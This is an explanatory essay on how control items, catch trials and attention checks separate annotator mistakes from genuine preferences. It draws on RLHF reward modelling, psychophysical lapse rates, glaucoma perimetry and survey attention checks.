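# Catch trials and control items for separating annotator mistakes from genuine preferences

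## What control items measure, and why choices alone do not reveal mistakes

A control item is a question whose right answer the researcher knows, placed among questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Researchers use control items to estimate how often people answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to what they see, believe or want. Several fields have their own names for them. Perception researchers run catch trials, such as trials with no stimulus. Survey researchers write attention checks, which everyone who reads them should answer the same way. Data-labeling firms mix in gold questions, which look like ordinary tasks.

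In an invented case, a hundred annotators, people paid to judge the output of AI systems, read the same two responses to a prompt, and 70 of them choose response A. Either of two explanations could produce this split. All hundred may prefer A but 60 of them answer at random, so the 40 attentive annotators choose A and so do half of the other 60. Or nobody may have made a mistake, and 30 annotators prefer response B. A developer can treat A as better for everyone if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, nearly a third of the annotators would rather have had B.

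Developers train AI systems on such counts through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues describe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). People compare pairs of outputs, and the developer fits a reward model, a program that scores outputs, so that differences in score predict which output people chose. The developer then trains the AI system to produce outputs that score well, and may repeat the process. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that the method relies on the assumptions that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the votes of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They accept this as a fair approximation where one response is clearly better, but doubt it for unfamiliar or value-laden questions.

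### The choice formula

A short formula puts the competing explanations of the 70% side by side:

P(A) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)·σ(β·(value of A − value of B))

P(A) is the probability that an annotator chooses A. The two values measure how good the annotator finds each response, on a scale with no natural unit. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choices depend on the difference in value. When β is zero, annotators choose at random, and when it is very high, they almost always pick the response they value more. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. For example, it turns 0 into 50%, 0.85 into 70% and 3 into 95%.

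The last parameter, λ, is the lapse rate, the share of answers that people give without regard to the content, however easy the question. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) gives a memory lapse or a sneeze as examples. Half of these answers pick A by chance, which is why the formula includes λ/2. Lapses also limit agreement, so with λ at 0.10, even a vastly better response gets only 95% of the votes. With λ at zero and β at one, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice in RLHF, though some early work added a fixed 10% rate of random answers to it.

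Lapses aside, β and the value difference enter the formula only as a product. A vote of 70% requires a product of about 0.85, which could mean a β of 1 and a difference of 0.85, or a β of 0.1 and a difference of 8.5. More annotators would make the estimate of this product more precise but would not show how to divide it between the two. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves more generally that when both quantities are unknown, the information choices carry about them has rank one, so the data constrain only a single combination of the two. An even split may therefore mean that the responses are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way annotators did not notice, for example because it is fluent but subtly misleading.

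If everyone had the same β on every question, this would do little harm, because doubling β and halving all the values would only change the units. But β varies. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, a task where the experimenter sets the true difference. The slope linking that difference to people's choices ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another, a factor of six. The slope combines the effects of attention, effort and eyesight on a perceptual task, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to people who compare AI responses.

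Differences in β can even cause a worse response to be ranked above a better one. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Small majorities of annotators prefer A to B and A to C, but a large majority prefers B to C because C's flaw is easy to see next to B. The majority picks the better response in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model that fits one score per response to these votes ranks B above A because B beats C by such a wide margin.

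Other kinds of choice data have the same problem. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes two imaginary people who each make the same three pairwise choices a hundred times. One follows a consistent ranking in every round but switches among three rankings from round to round. The other prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first in every round. Their choice percentages are almost identical (66, 67 and 33 for one; 66, 66 and 34 for the other). Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers cannot estimate β without a calibration reward, meaning questions on which they already know the values. A related proof shows that behaviour alone does not determine preferences.

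### The basic correction

Control items supply some of that outside knowledge. Suppose the researcher adds pairs in which one option is so much better that σ is practically 1, such as a sound answer against a page of garbled text. Annotators then choose wrongly only when they lapse and happen to pick the worse option, which occurs on a share λ/2 of these pairs.

In an invented example, annotators choose wrongly on 5% of the control items. If they choose between the two options at random when they lapse, another 5% of their answers are lapses that happened to be right, so λ is 0.10. For the original pair, the formula becomes 0.70 = 0.05 + 0.90·σ, which gives σ = (0.70 − 0.05)/0.90, or about 72%.

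The correction is only two percentage points, but the control items also rule out the explanation that every vote for B was a mistake. If 60% of all answers had been random guesses, annotators would have missed 30% of the control items, and the same arithmetic would have corrected the 70% to 100%. The correction cannot explain the remaining 28%. Those votes may come from people who firmly prefer B, or from people who find the two responses nearly equal and could choose either.

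Epidemiologists call this calculation the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on screening tests. It uses separate error rates for people who have a disease and people who don't, and gives the same 72% when both are 5%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study suggested that the test detects 94% of infections and gives a negative result for 97% of uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. About four fifths of the variance arises because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people. A correction based on a few dozen control items has the same weakness, especially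 when the share it corrects is close to zero or one.

Besides the coin tosses, the step from 70% to 72% rests on three assumptions.

A control item's known answer has to be right for every annotator. If two of every five misses come from people who really do prefer the "wrong" response, lapses account for wrong answers on only 3% of the control items instead of 5%, and the corrected figure is 71%. This hardly changes the estimate, but it matters much more to anyone who uses control items to decide which annotators to dismiss, because some would be dismissed for a genuine preference.

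Control items also work only if annotators treat them like any other question. Annotators who recognise one and know that their pay depends on it have a reason to slow down. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) predicts, from a model in which attention takes effort, that lapses become rarer and choices follow the true difference more closely as the stakes rise. The supporting figures come from simulated responses, not observations of people. If the prediction holds, a control item that annotators know affects their pay understates the lapse rate on other questions.

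Finally, the correction assumes that errors are equally frequent on control items and ordinary pairs. This is the least plausible of the assumptions, because control items are easy by design. If annotators err on 15% of ordinary pairs and 5% of control items, the true figure for the example is 79%, but the correction still returns 72%. A control item that is too hard causes the opposite problem. When the product of β and the value difference is 2.9, attentive annotators answer 5% of control items wrongly even with no lapses, and the researcher subtracts random guesses that no one made.

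Asking annotators the same question twice checks for mistakes without requiring a known answer. Birnbaum's model assumes that each person holds a fixed preference during a session and records the opposite with probability e, the flip rate. If p is the share who truly prefer A, the chance of choosing A both times is p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e². The chance of switching is 2e(1 − e), which does not depend on p. We can therefore estimate e from the share who switch, then use e to estimate p. If 9.5% of annotators switch, e is 5%, and correcting for it again turns the 70% into 72%.

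Real people switch more than that. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Zhang et al., 2026) puts consistency in repeated risky choices at about 75–85%. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If preferences are stable, switching rates of 15% to 25% on a two-way question would correspond to flip rates of roughly 8% to 15%.

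Repeat items and control items pick up different things, as three invented explanations of the 70% show:

| Explanation of the 70% | Wrong answers on control items | Switches when asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| All strongly prefer A; each annotator tosses a coin on 60% of questions | 30% | 42% |
| 30% firmly prefer B; nobody errs | 0% | 0% |
| All find A slightly better and answer attentively | about 0% | 42% |

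Researchers using only repeat items could not distinguish annotators who choose at random from attentive annotators facing a close call. If they used only control items, they could not tell whether a split in choices came from attentive annotators facing a close call or from a group in which a minority firmly disagrees with the majority.

### Five sources of a surprising answer

So far "error" has meant whatever the formula treats as noise. A vote for B can come about in at least five ways, and "error" describes some of them better than others. One test of a mistake is whether the person would take the answer back. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to obey, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where their choices broke those rules. Many revised their choices to comply.

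The clearest kind of mistake is a slip, where the annotator prefers A but records B. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, list misreading, misremembering and pressing the wrong button as errors, and distinguish them from a true change of preference, where the person now weighs the information differently. They also let each question have its own error rate, which is more cautious than the basic correction. Control items detect slips well because annotators can press the wrong button on easy questions too.

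Inattention comes in degrees. An annotator who clicks through without reading adds to λ and will be caught by a garbled control item. An annotator who skims will notice the garbled text but still miss a false claim in the third paragraph of a polished answer. In the formula, the skimming annotator has a low β on the pairs where the difference is hard to see, but may have a perfect record on the control items.

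An annotator who misunderstands a task may read carefully but answer a different question. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott gave people a card they could exchange for $2 in cash, then used a standard pricing procedure to measure what it was worth to them. The procedure did not return $2. Cason and Plott attribute the gap to mistakes by some of the subjects, and point out that the distorted answers had properties that other researchers cite as evidence of unusual preferences. Misunderstandings in annotation can be subtler. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Repeat items won't reveal this difference if each annotator is consistent, and neither will garbled text, because all three will reject it.

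Some people have no opinion but answer anyway, out of politeness or because the form requires it. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. The idea goes back to *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964), which used a study in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 65% took the same side again, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is roughly the result one would see if 30% held fixed opinions and the other 70% picked a side at random each time. People can really change their minds in two years, so this estimate probably overstates how many answered at random. Control items can't detect non-attitudes, because nobody lacks an opinion on a question with an obvious answer.

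The last possibility is that the annotator holds a minority preference for B and would choose it again. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in two datasets with several annotators per pair. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to taste or vague prompts. Length was a factor in 38% and 44% of the cases, compared with 14% and 24% for errors in the responses, which some annotators may have overlooked. The categories are plausible, and the researchers agreed moderately well when they applied them separately. But they relied on existing votes and did not ask the annotators any new questions. A difference in length could explain why an annotator preferred the shorter response, but the lengths would also differ if the annotator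 had pressed the wrong button.

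## Catch trials in perception experiments and eye tests

Perception researchers have an advantage over researchers who study preferences, because they control what people see. Catch trials rely on the fact that an experimenter who asks whether a light came on already knows the answer, and can make the light bright enough for anyone with working eyes to see.

On a no-stimulus catch trial, the experimenter asks the usual question but shows nothing, so anyone who reports a light has given a false alarm. On an unmistakable catch trial, the light is so bright that a person who fails to report it probably looked away or pressed the wrong button. An experiment that asks people whether they saw something needs both kinds, because someone who always answers "yes" passes every unmistakable trial and someone who always answers "no" passes every no-stimulus trial.

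Researchers can use false alarms to correct for guessing. Suppose a person reports a light on 20% of blank trials and on 60% of trials with a faint light. If the false alarms are guesses, the person presumably guesses "yes" as often when they miss a faint light. The 60% is then the share p of faint lights the person saw, plus 20% of the rest. So 0.60 = p + 0.20·(1 − p), which gives p = 0.50, or 50%.

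A false alarm can come from a willingness to say yes on weak evidence rather than from guessing. People differ in how sure they want to be before they say yes, and someone willing to report the faintest flicker will give more false alarms even while paying full attention. The share of blank trials can also change how readily people say yes. Many experiments avoid the problem by showing the light in one of two intervals and asking which one it was. Anyone who saw nothing has to guess and is right half the time, however cautious they are. These experiments don't need blank trials, but they still need trials where the light is unmistakable.

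### The psychometric function

The psychometric function gives the probability of a correct answer at each stimulus strength x:

P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ − δ)·F(x)

F describes perception itself and rises from 0 to 1 as the stimulus gets stronger. The guess rate γ is the probability of answering correctly when the stimulus is invisible, which is 0.5 with two options. The ceiling error δ is the share of wrong answers that remains however strong the stimulus becomes. If people guess at random between the two options when they lapse, δ is half the lapse rate. Perception researchers often call δ itself the lapse rate, so comparisons between studies can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

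Two further numbers describe F. The threshold is the stimulus strength at which F reaches a chosen level, often one half, which corresponds to about 75% correct when there are two options. A person with a low threshold can detect weak stimuli. The slope measures how steeply F rises at the threshold, so a person with a steep slope goes from guessing to near certainty over a narrow range of strengths.

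This formula is nearly the same as the one for choices between AI responses, with stimulus strength in place of the difference in value and the slope in place of the rationality coefficient. But here the experimenter knows x and can vary it, which makes it possible to estimate the slope and the lapse rate separately, provided the experiment includes the right trials.

### What one blink does to an estimate

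For a long time, researchers commonly set δ to zero because they assumed that attentive adults hardly ever lapse. Wichmann and Hill (2001) showed how badly this can go with a hypothetical observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials, with a different stimulus strength in each block. In the block with the strongest stimulus, the observer answers the first 49 trials correctly but blinks on the last one, has to guess, and guesses wrong. The score for that block falls from 100% to 98%.

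| Data in the strongest block | Assumption about the ceiling | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 49 of 49 correct | fixed at 100%, or free to vary | 1.045 |
| 49 of 50 correct | fixed at 100% | 0.560 |
| 49 of 50 correct | free to vary | 1.062 |

One answer out of 300 nearly halves the slope if the researcher assumes that lapses never happen. If the ceiling is free to vary, the fitted δ is 1.4% and the slope hardly changes.

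This happens because the curve is fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the observed answers most probable. In practice, the computer adds up the logarithms of the answers' probabilities and searches for the curve with the highest total. A correct answer that the curve makes almost certain barely changes the total, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, but an error that the curve makes almost impossible lowers it greatly.

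We can work out how much the blink matters from the Weibull curve that Wichmann and Hill fitted before it, F(x) = 1 − e^(−(x/1.573)^4.36). At the strongest stimulus, x = 3.5, the chance of a wrong answer is about three in a quadrillion, which has a natural logarithm of about −33. For an error at the strength where people are right 75% of the time, the logarithm is only −1.4. The blink therefore counts against the old curve as heavily as about 24 errors near the threshold. If the ceiling is fixed at 100%, the fit can make the error less improbable only by flattening the whole curve, even though the flatter curve fits the other five blocks poorly. If the ceiling is free to vary, a δ of 1.4% raises the error's log probability to about −4.3, and the curve can keep the shape that fits the other 299 answers.

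The example is extreme because the last stimulus is so much stronger than the others. To test more ordinary experiments, Wichmann and Hill ran 672,000 simulations with seven ways of spacing the stimuli and ceiling errors of up to 5%. Fixing δ at zero made the estimated slope up to 30% too low. Collecting more data left the bias the same size but narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value, so with 960 trials the true value frequently lay outside the 95% interval.

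Their remedy was to let δ vary between 0 and 6%. In their simulations, this gave essentially unbiased thresholds and slopes with at least 480 trials. Fixing δ at a small positive number worked only when that number was within about one percentage point of the truth, which is also a reason to be careful with the fixed rate of random answers in some reward models. In Wichmann's own data, the fitted δ ranged from 0 to 5% even for a single observer.

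Wichmann and Hill warn that the fitted δ is a poor estimate of how often someone really lapses, because lapses are rare and most of them fall on trials where ordinary errors are common enough to hide them. This mattered little to them because they wanted thresholds and slopes, and included δ only to protect those estimates. A researcher who wants to know the lapse rate itself cannot simply use the fitted value.

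### Trials near the ceiling

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed that fixing δ at zero biased the estimates, but, contrary to the original result, letting it vary did not remove the bias. Prins's later web page, *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, reports that the problem was especially marked with adaptive methods, which choose each stimulus based on the person's previous answers. These methods save time by concentrating trials near the threshold, so they may collect very few near the ceiling.

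*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, from the Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting these curves, shows how a fit can indicate lapses that never happened. In its example, a simulated observer who never lapses completes 3,000 trials, 600 at each of five stimulus strengths. The scores run from 61.5% correct for the weakest stimulus to about 85% for the strongest. A curve that keeps rising to 100% fits these scores well, but so does one that levels off at 90%, with a different threshold and slope compensating for the lower ceiling. The two curves separate only at strengths that the experiment didn't use. The best-fitting curve has a ceiling error of 6.6%, although the observer's true figure is zero.

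A large experiment can contain almost no information about lapses, just as a large number of votes on AI responses cannot separate the rationality coefficient from the value difference. In a perception experiment, though, the experimenter can present some stimuli at a strength so high that any error is almost certainly a lapse. These are catch trials, which Palamedes Toolbox calls "free trials". They provide a direct estimate of the lapse parameter δ, which makes the remaining trials much more informative about the threshold and slope. Prins has also devised an adaptive method that inserts very strong stimuli only when they would improve the estimates the researcher cares about.

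The same page recommends fitting one lapse rate to all the conditions a person completes, so that the estimate is based on more trials. This assumes that lapses are equally common in every condition, which the page says is "usually" fair because a lapse by definition has nothing to do with the stimulus. Evidence from rats, discussed below, puts this assumption in doubt.

### How often children and adults miss easy trials

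Catch trials are most needed with people who find it hard to concentrate. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes an earlier study in which 350 schoolchildren aged 7 to 12 judged differences in the pitch of sounds. They got 19% of the easy catch trials wrong, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Trained adults rarely have an error rate as high as 5%. If the children had two options and guessed whenever they lapsed, a 19% error rate would mean that they lapsed on 38% of trials. The wide spread suggests that some children may instead have struggled to hear a pitch difference that most found easy.

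Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, took more care to rule this out. In a space game, 31 children aged 6 to 7, 39 children aged 7 to 9 and 19 adults judged which of two rockets had stars moving faster past its window. On catch trials, one set of stars moved more than five times as fast as the other. The children had to get four of these trials right in a row before the measurements began, so they understood the question and could see the difference. Even so, the younger children made more errors on catch trials than the older ones, who made more than the adults. The errors came throughout the session, so tiredness at the end is unlikely to explain them.

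Each of the three measuring procedures contained only 16 catch trials, so the lowest nonzero estimate of a child's lapse rate was 12.5% (one error in 16 is 6.25%, doubled to allow for lucky guesses). A child who lapses on 10% of trials has a 44% chance of getting all 16 right, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the child was attentive throughout. Manning and colleagues found correlations of 0.56 to 0.70 between catch-trial errors and the lapse rates from the fitted curves, but these are partly due to the catch trials being included in the fits.

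People who missed at least one catch trial also had worse thresholds, needing an average speed difference of 1.37 degrees per second, compared with 0.97 for people who missed none. Lapses may have raised their thresholds, or people who were poor at judging speed may also have found the catch trials harder. To estimate the effect of lapses alone, Manning and colleagues simulated a child of constant ability at increasing lapse rates. Lapsing on a quarter of all trials raised the fitted threshold by about 0.2 degrees per second, while the actual gap between the youngest children and the adults was about 0.8. Lapses at that rate would explain only about a quarter of the gap, so most of it is probably a real difference in perception.

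Here catch trials provided an answer that thresholds alone could not have, even though the estimate for each child was crude. Manning and colleagues caution, however, that a child may also fail an easy trial because they have forgotten which answer goes with which rocket or have become bored with the game.

### Are errors on easy trials noise?

Several experiments with animals now suggest that some lapses result from how the animal decides. Wichmann and Hill suggest that an observer whose ceiling error is above 6% needs encouragement or possibly replacement, but that advice presupposes that lapses are accidents unrelated to the decision.

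*Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues, 2021) analysed 347,537 trials from 17 rats. On each trial, a rat heard a series of clicks, saw a series of flashes, or got both together, and had to judge whether the series was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. It earned a drop of water for going to the right-hand port after a fast series or the left-hand port after a slow one. The fitted lapse rate was 0.06 when the rats had both sound and light, 0.17 with light alone and 0.21 with sound alone.

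If lapses were slips of movement, they should have been equally common in all three conditions, because the movement was the same. Inattention could explain the lapses better, because flashes and clicks together might hold a rat's attention better than either alone. To test this, the researchers mixed in trials on which the flashes came at 12 per second, too close to the boundary to be of much use, while the clicks varied as usual. These trials were as bright and noisy as the ordinary combined ones, and a rat could not tell them apart without attending to them, so an inattentive rat should have lapsed equally often on both. But the rats lapsed more often when the flashes were uninformative.

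Pisupati and colleagues propose that the rats were exploring. An animal benefits from occasionally trying the option that seems worse, in case its value has changed. It has more reason to explore while it is unsure what each option is worth, and it takes longer to learn this when the signals are hard to read. On this account, a rat may correctly recognise a fast series and still go left to see what happens.

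Changing the rewards provided a sharper test. The researchers raised the amount of water on the right, the correct side for fast series, from 24 to 36 microlitres and kept the amount on the left the same. If lapses were slips, nothing should have changed. If they came from inattention, rats that missed the signal should have guessed "right" more often, making fewer errors on fast series and more on slow ones. If they came from exploration, errors should have fallen on fast series and stayed the same on slow ones, which is what happened. In other rats, cutting the reward on the right to 16 microlitres increased errors on fast series only. The same happened when the researchers rewarded five rats half the time for wrongly going left after a fast series.

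Each of the experiments that changed the amount of water used only three rats. The lapse rates also come from fitted curves, so Prins's objection has some merit. The conditions with more lapses were also the ones in which the rats found the signals harder to read, and a series of 16 clicks per second may not have been near the ceiling for every rat. Pisupati and colleagues counted only errors that the fitted curve assigned to the ceiling, but this works only if the fit can locate the ceiling. The reward results are harder to dismiss in this way, since a simple shift of the curve would have changed the errors at both ends.

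The rats also completed some "sure-bet" trials, on which a lamp lit up at the port that held the water. They chose correctly on about 99% of these trials, and changing the rewards made no difference. A researcher who relied on these trials as control items would have concluded that the rats lapsed on less than 2% of trials, but the fitted lapse rates on the main task ranged from 6% to 21%. A control item can be so easy that it removes the uncertainty that causes errors on other items.

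When Pisupati and colleagues fitted one lapse rate to all conditions in the same experiment, the rats appeared to combine sound and light better than a perfect observer could, which is impossible. Fitting a separate rate to each condition removed this effect.

A study of monkeys supports the same conclusion. In *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses*, Ebitz, Sleezer and colleagues (2019) had two macaques choose pictures by a hidden rule about colour or shape, which changed without warning after 15 correct choices. Over 89 sessions, the more often the monkeys broke a rule they had already learned, the less they persisted with the old rule after it changed (a correlation of −0.52). If they had been tired or bored, both breaking a learned rule and persisting with an old one would be expected to become more common together. In one of the two monkeys, however, the correlation was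 weak and could have been due to chance.

### Errors left over from the previous trial

Like exploration, a bias from earlier trials can produce what looks like a lapse. In *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024) studied 152 rats that heard clicks from the left and right and had to turn towards the side with more clicks. The correct side was set independently on every trial, so earlier trials did not help predict it. Even so, many rats tended to repeat a choice that had just earned water and to switch after one that had not.

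In the researchers' model, a rat adds up the evidence for each side until the total reaches one of two limits. Past rewards determine where the total starts. A rat that has just won on the right starts closer to the right-hand limit, and if the head start is large, even a strong run of clicks on the left may not overcome it. The evidence still matters on any one trial, but when a researcher averages over trials with different starting points, the resulting curve seems to level off below 100%, just as it would if the rat sometimes ignored the clicks. The researchers call these errors "apparent lapses" and reserve "true lapses" for answers that do not depend on the evidence.

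On average, 17% of the rats' lapses varied with the previous trial (standard deviation 12 percentage points). Adding the history-dependent starting point improved the model for 147 of the 152 rats, after a penalty for its extra complexity. Six other rats, which could respond whenever they liked, were faster on errors than on correct answers, as expected if many errors began close to the wrong limit.

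Most lapses, then, did not follow from the previous trial, and the model still includes a term for true lapses. A version in which inattentive rats fall back on the side they already favoured fits the choices about as well, so inattention may still contribute to the errors that depend on history. Gupta and colleagues also note that such large effects are common in rodents but not in humans or other primates. The distinction between apparent and true lapses is still useful because it is easy to check. Unlike true lapses caused by slips of the hand, apparent lapses should become rarer as the stimulus gets stronger and should lean towards whichever choice was rewarded last time.

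### What higher stakes change

Psychometric functions usually treat the slope and the ceiling as separate facts about a person. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, whose prediction about stakes came up earlier, derives both from a single decision about how much effort to spend. Let p(x) be the probability of choosing "right" at stimulus strength x, and p′(x) the rate at which it changes. If all stimuli are equally common, the cost of attention is proportional to the sum, over all strengths, of

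p′(x)² / (p(x)·(1 − p(x)))

The numerator is large where p changes quickly, that is, where the person responds differently to stimuli that are hard to tell apart. A person who always gave the same mixture of answers would incur no penalty, but would be right no more often than chance. The best compromise is an S-shaped curve, steep where the correct answer changes from left to right and flatter towards the ends.

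Multiplying every payoff by ten affects this compromise in the same way as dividing the effort of attention by ten, so higher stakes change both the slope and the ceiling. A researcher who raises people's pay but assumes their lapse rate stays the same would therefore attribute some of the improvement to the wrong parameter.

The rat experiments do not test this directly, because they changed the reward on one side only. Their results also show, however, that rewards can alter the error rate on the easiest trials. A lapse rate measured at one level of pay may therefore not reliably predict the lapse rate at another, even for the same person and task.

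### Catch trials in glaucoma tests

Eye clinics use catch trials every day and have had to deal with the possibility that the results reflect the disease. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and gradually takes away parts of the visual field. In perimetry, the usual test, patients look at a fixed point and press a button whenever they see a small light elsewhere. The machine varies the brightness at several dozen locations (54 in one common version) and estimates the faintest light the patient can see at each.

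The *European Headache Federation guideline on idiopathic intracranial hypertension* describes two kinds of catch trial. To check for false positives, the machine makes its normal whirring noise as if it were about to show a light, but shows none. A "trigger happy" patient presses the button anyway. To check for false negatives, the machine retests a location with a brighter light than the patient needed to see there before. The guideline attributes a missed light to tiredness or inattention, and gives 33% as the acceptable limit for both kinds of error.

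Pressing the button without seeing a light makes the eye appear more sensitive than it is and can hide a loss of vision, while missing visible lights makes the eye appear worse than it is.

Bengtsson and Heijl (2000), in *False-Negative Responses in Glaucoma Perimetry*, examined past test results to see whether false negatives indicate how well a patient performs the test or how reliable the result is. They found that these errors are related to eye damage as well as attention. The slope of the psychometric function may explain why. In a healthy part of the visual field the curve is steep, so a light somewhat brighter than the threshold is almost impossible to miss. In a damaged part the curve can be much shallower. If a patient sees the brighter light there only 80% of the time (an invented figure), they will fail one in five false-negative trials even with perfect attention. This can happen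 because the machine sets the brightness of a supposedly unmistakable light without any information about the slope.

This is the same problem as the overly hard control item in the invented example about AI responses, but here it has medical consequences. A clinic that discards every test with many false negatives will tend to discard the tests of its sickest patients. Bengtsson and Hoste (2008), in *Rate of false positive answers is the only reliable reliability parameter*, advise doctors to disregard false negatives in patients who have lost part of their visual field. *Impact of Different Visual Field Testing Paradigms on Sample Size Requirements*, a study of glaucoma trial design, instead excluded tests with more than 33% false negatives, except in eyes whose average sensitivity was more than 12 decibels below normal.

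False positives do not have this problem, since damage to the eye cannot make an absent light visible. However, *An improved method to estimate frequency of false positive answers* (Olsson, Bengtsson and colleagues, 1997) points out that a patient can sit through only so many extra trials, so estimates of the false positive rate are inexact. Some machines show a light on the blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and nobody can see anything. According to *Fundus-controlled perimetry (microperimetry)*, a review of a related test, this typically happens about once a minute, which also gives only a rough estimate.

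Olsson and colleagues therefore developed a way to estimate false positives from information in the test itself. The Swedish Interactive Thresholding Algorithm (SITA), which now runs many of these tests, uses the timing of the button presses. A patient needs a moment to react to a light, so a press that comes too soon after it, or long after it has gone, cannot be a response to it. Ordinary trials can therefore reveal false positives without separate blank trials. *Response time and response time variability as indicators of response quality* proposes also tracking how much a patient's reaction times vary, compared with the first minute or two of the same test. The machine could then alert the examiner in time to give the patient a rest.

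Even with a better estimate of the error rate, doctors must decide how many false positives are too many. Bengtsson and Hoste describe an older limit as arbitrary and recommend 15%, which about 95% of healthy people stay below. Exceeding that limit shows that a patient presses the button unusually often, but not that the map of the patient's vision is wrong. In *False Positive Responses in Standard Automated Perimetry*, Heijl, Patella and colleagues tested 126 patients with glaucoma or suspected glaucoma, using three versions of SITA at each of two visits, and compared the changes in the results with the rates of false positives. The changes were only weakly related to those rates, except in severe glaucoma. Heijl and colleagues conclude that the recommended limits may need revision, since a doctor who rejects every test above them may discard many usable ones.

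## Attention checks in surveys

Survey researchers also throw out data when a respondent fails control items, usually all of that person's answers. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of the 139 articles a leading psychology journal published in 2019 used attention checks to exclude respondents. Opinion questions have no equivalent of the unmistakably bright light, so survey researchers insert a different sort of question.

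The instructional manipulation check hides an instruction in a block of text above what looks like an ordinary question. In a well-known version from *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009), people seem to be choosing the sports they play, but the text tells them to ignore the sports and click on the title. An instructed-response item is shorter and tells people which answer to select, such as "Somewhat agree". A bogus item is a statement that nobody should endorse, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns".

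These checks catch different people. Someone who clicks at random among five options passes an instructed-response item one time in five. Someone who disagrees with everything always passes the leprechaun item, just as a patient who never presses the button passes every blank trial in an eye test. Someone who reads the questions but skips the instructions above them passes both of these items but fails the one about sports.

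### The price of a soda

Oppenheimer and colleagues first gave their check on paper to students. Of those with no plans to study psychology, 29% failed, compared with 17.5% of those considering it. When students without such plans filled in the form under supervision, 14% failed.

The next experiment tested whether dropping these people improves a study. The researchers asked 213 people to imagine a hot day on the beach and to name the most they would pay for a soda, which a friend would buy from either a "run-down grocery store" or a "fancy resort". Earlier research had found that people offer more at the resort, but anyone who skims the question may miss the few words that differ. The check came afterwards, and 46% failed it. Those who passed offered an average of $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store. Those who failed offered $2.43 at the resort and $3.05 at the store, a difference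 that could easily be due to chance. In the whole sample, the effect disappeared.

Dropping the people who failed the check, almost half the sample, made the estimate more precise because their offers had about seven times the variance of offers from people who passed. The standard error of the price difference, roughly calculated from the published figures, fell from 51 cents for the full sample to 35 cents for the 115 people who passed. The price difference rose from about 25 cents to 99 cents.

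The evidence that the two groups really responded differently is weaker. A direct test of whether the resort made more difference to people who passed gave a p-value of 0.125, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. A second question, about whether to sit through a football game in the freezing cold after paying for the ticket, showed a similar pattern with even weaker support.

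Oppenheimer and colleagues also considered whether the people who failed might have read about the resort and not cared, in which case dropping them would remove a genuine preference. In another experiment, 144 people had to pass the check before they could continue. A third of them failed at the first attempt, and one person needed five. After passing, these people offered $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store, much like those who had passed straight away ($2.96 and $2.02). Their insensitivity to the resort in the earlier experiment therefore looks like a mistake rather than a preference. The check may have done more than make them read, since Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) warn in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that such a check can change how people approach later questions. Even so, making people try again gives researchers evidence about why they failed, which deleting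 them does not.

### Wrong answers from people who were reading

The simplest way to find out why someone agreed with a bogus item is to ask them. Curran and Hauser (2019) had people talk through their answers to a series of such items and found that some gave valid reasons for the supposedly invalid answer. This was much more common for some items than others, and items that researchers had developed for the purpose tended to work better than improvised ones. Rosenzweig, Edelman and Moss, who work with the survey company CloudResearch, give examples of these reasons. People who agreed that they were paid biweekly by leprechauns could be agreeing only that they were paid every two weeks. Others didn't know what "parabanjology" was but thought it sounded interesting and didn't want to rule it out.

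People may also understand an instruction and choose not to follow it. *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* (2022), by Silber and colleagues, reports that 61% of those who failed a check seem to have failed it deliberately. Most respondents understood why researchers use checks, but some found them controlling or annoying. More people passed when the survey gave an understandable reason for the check.

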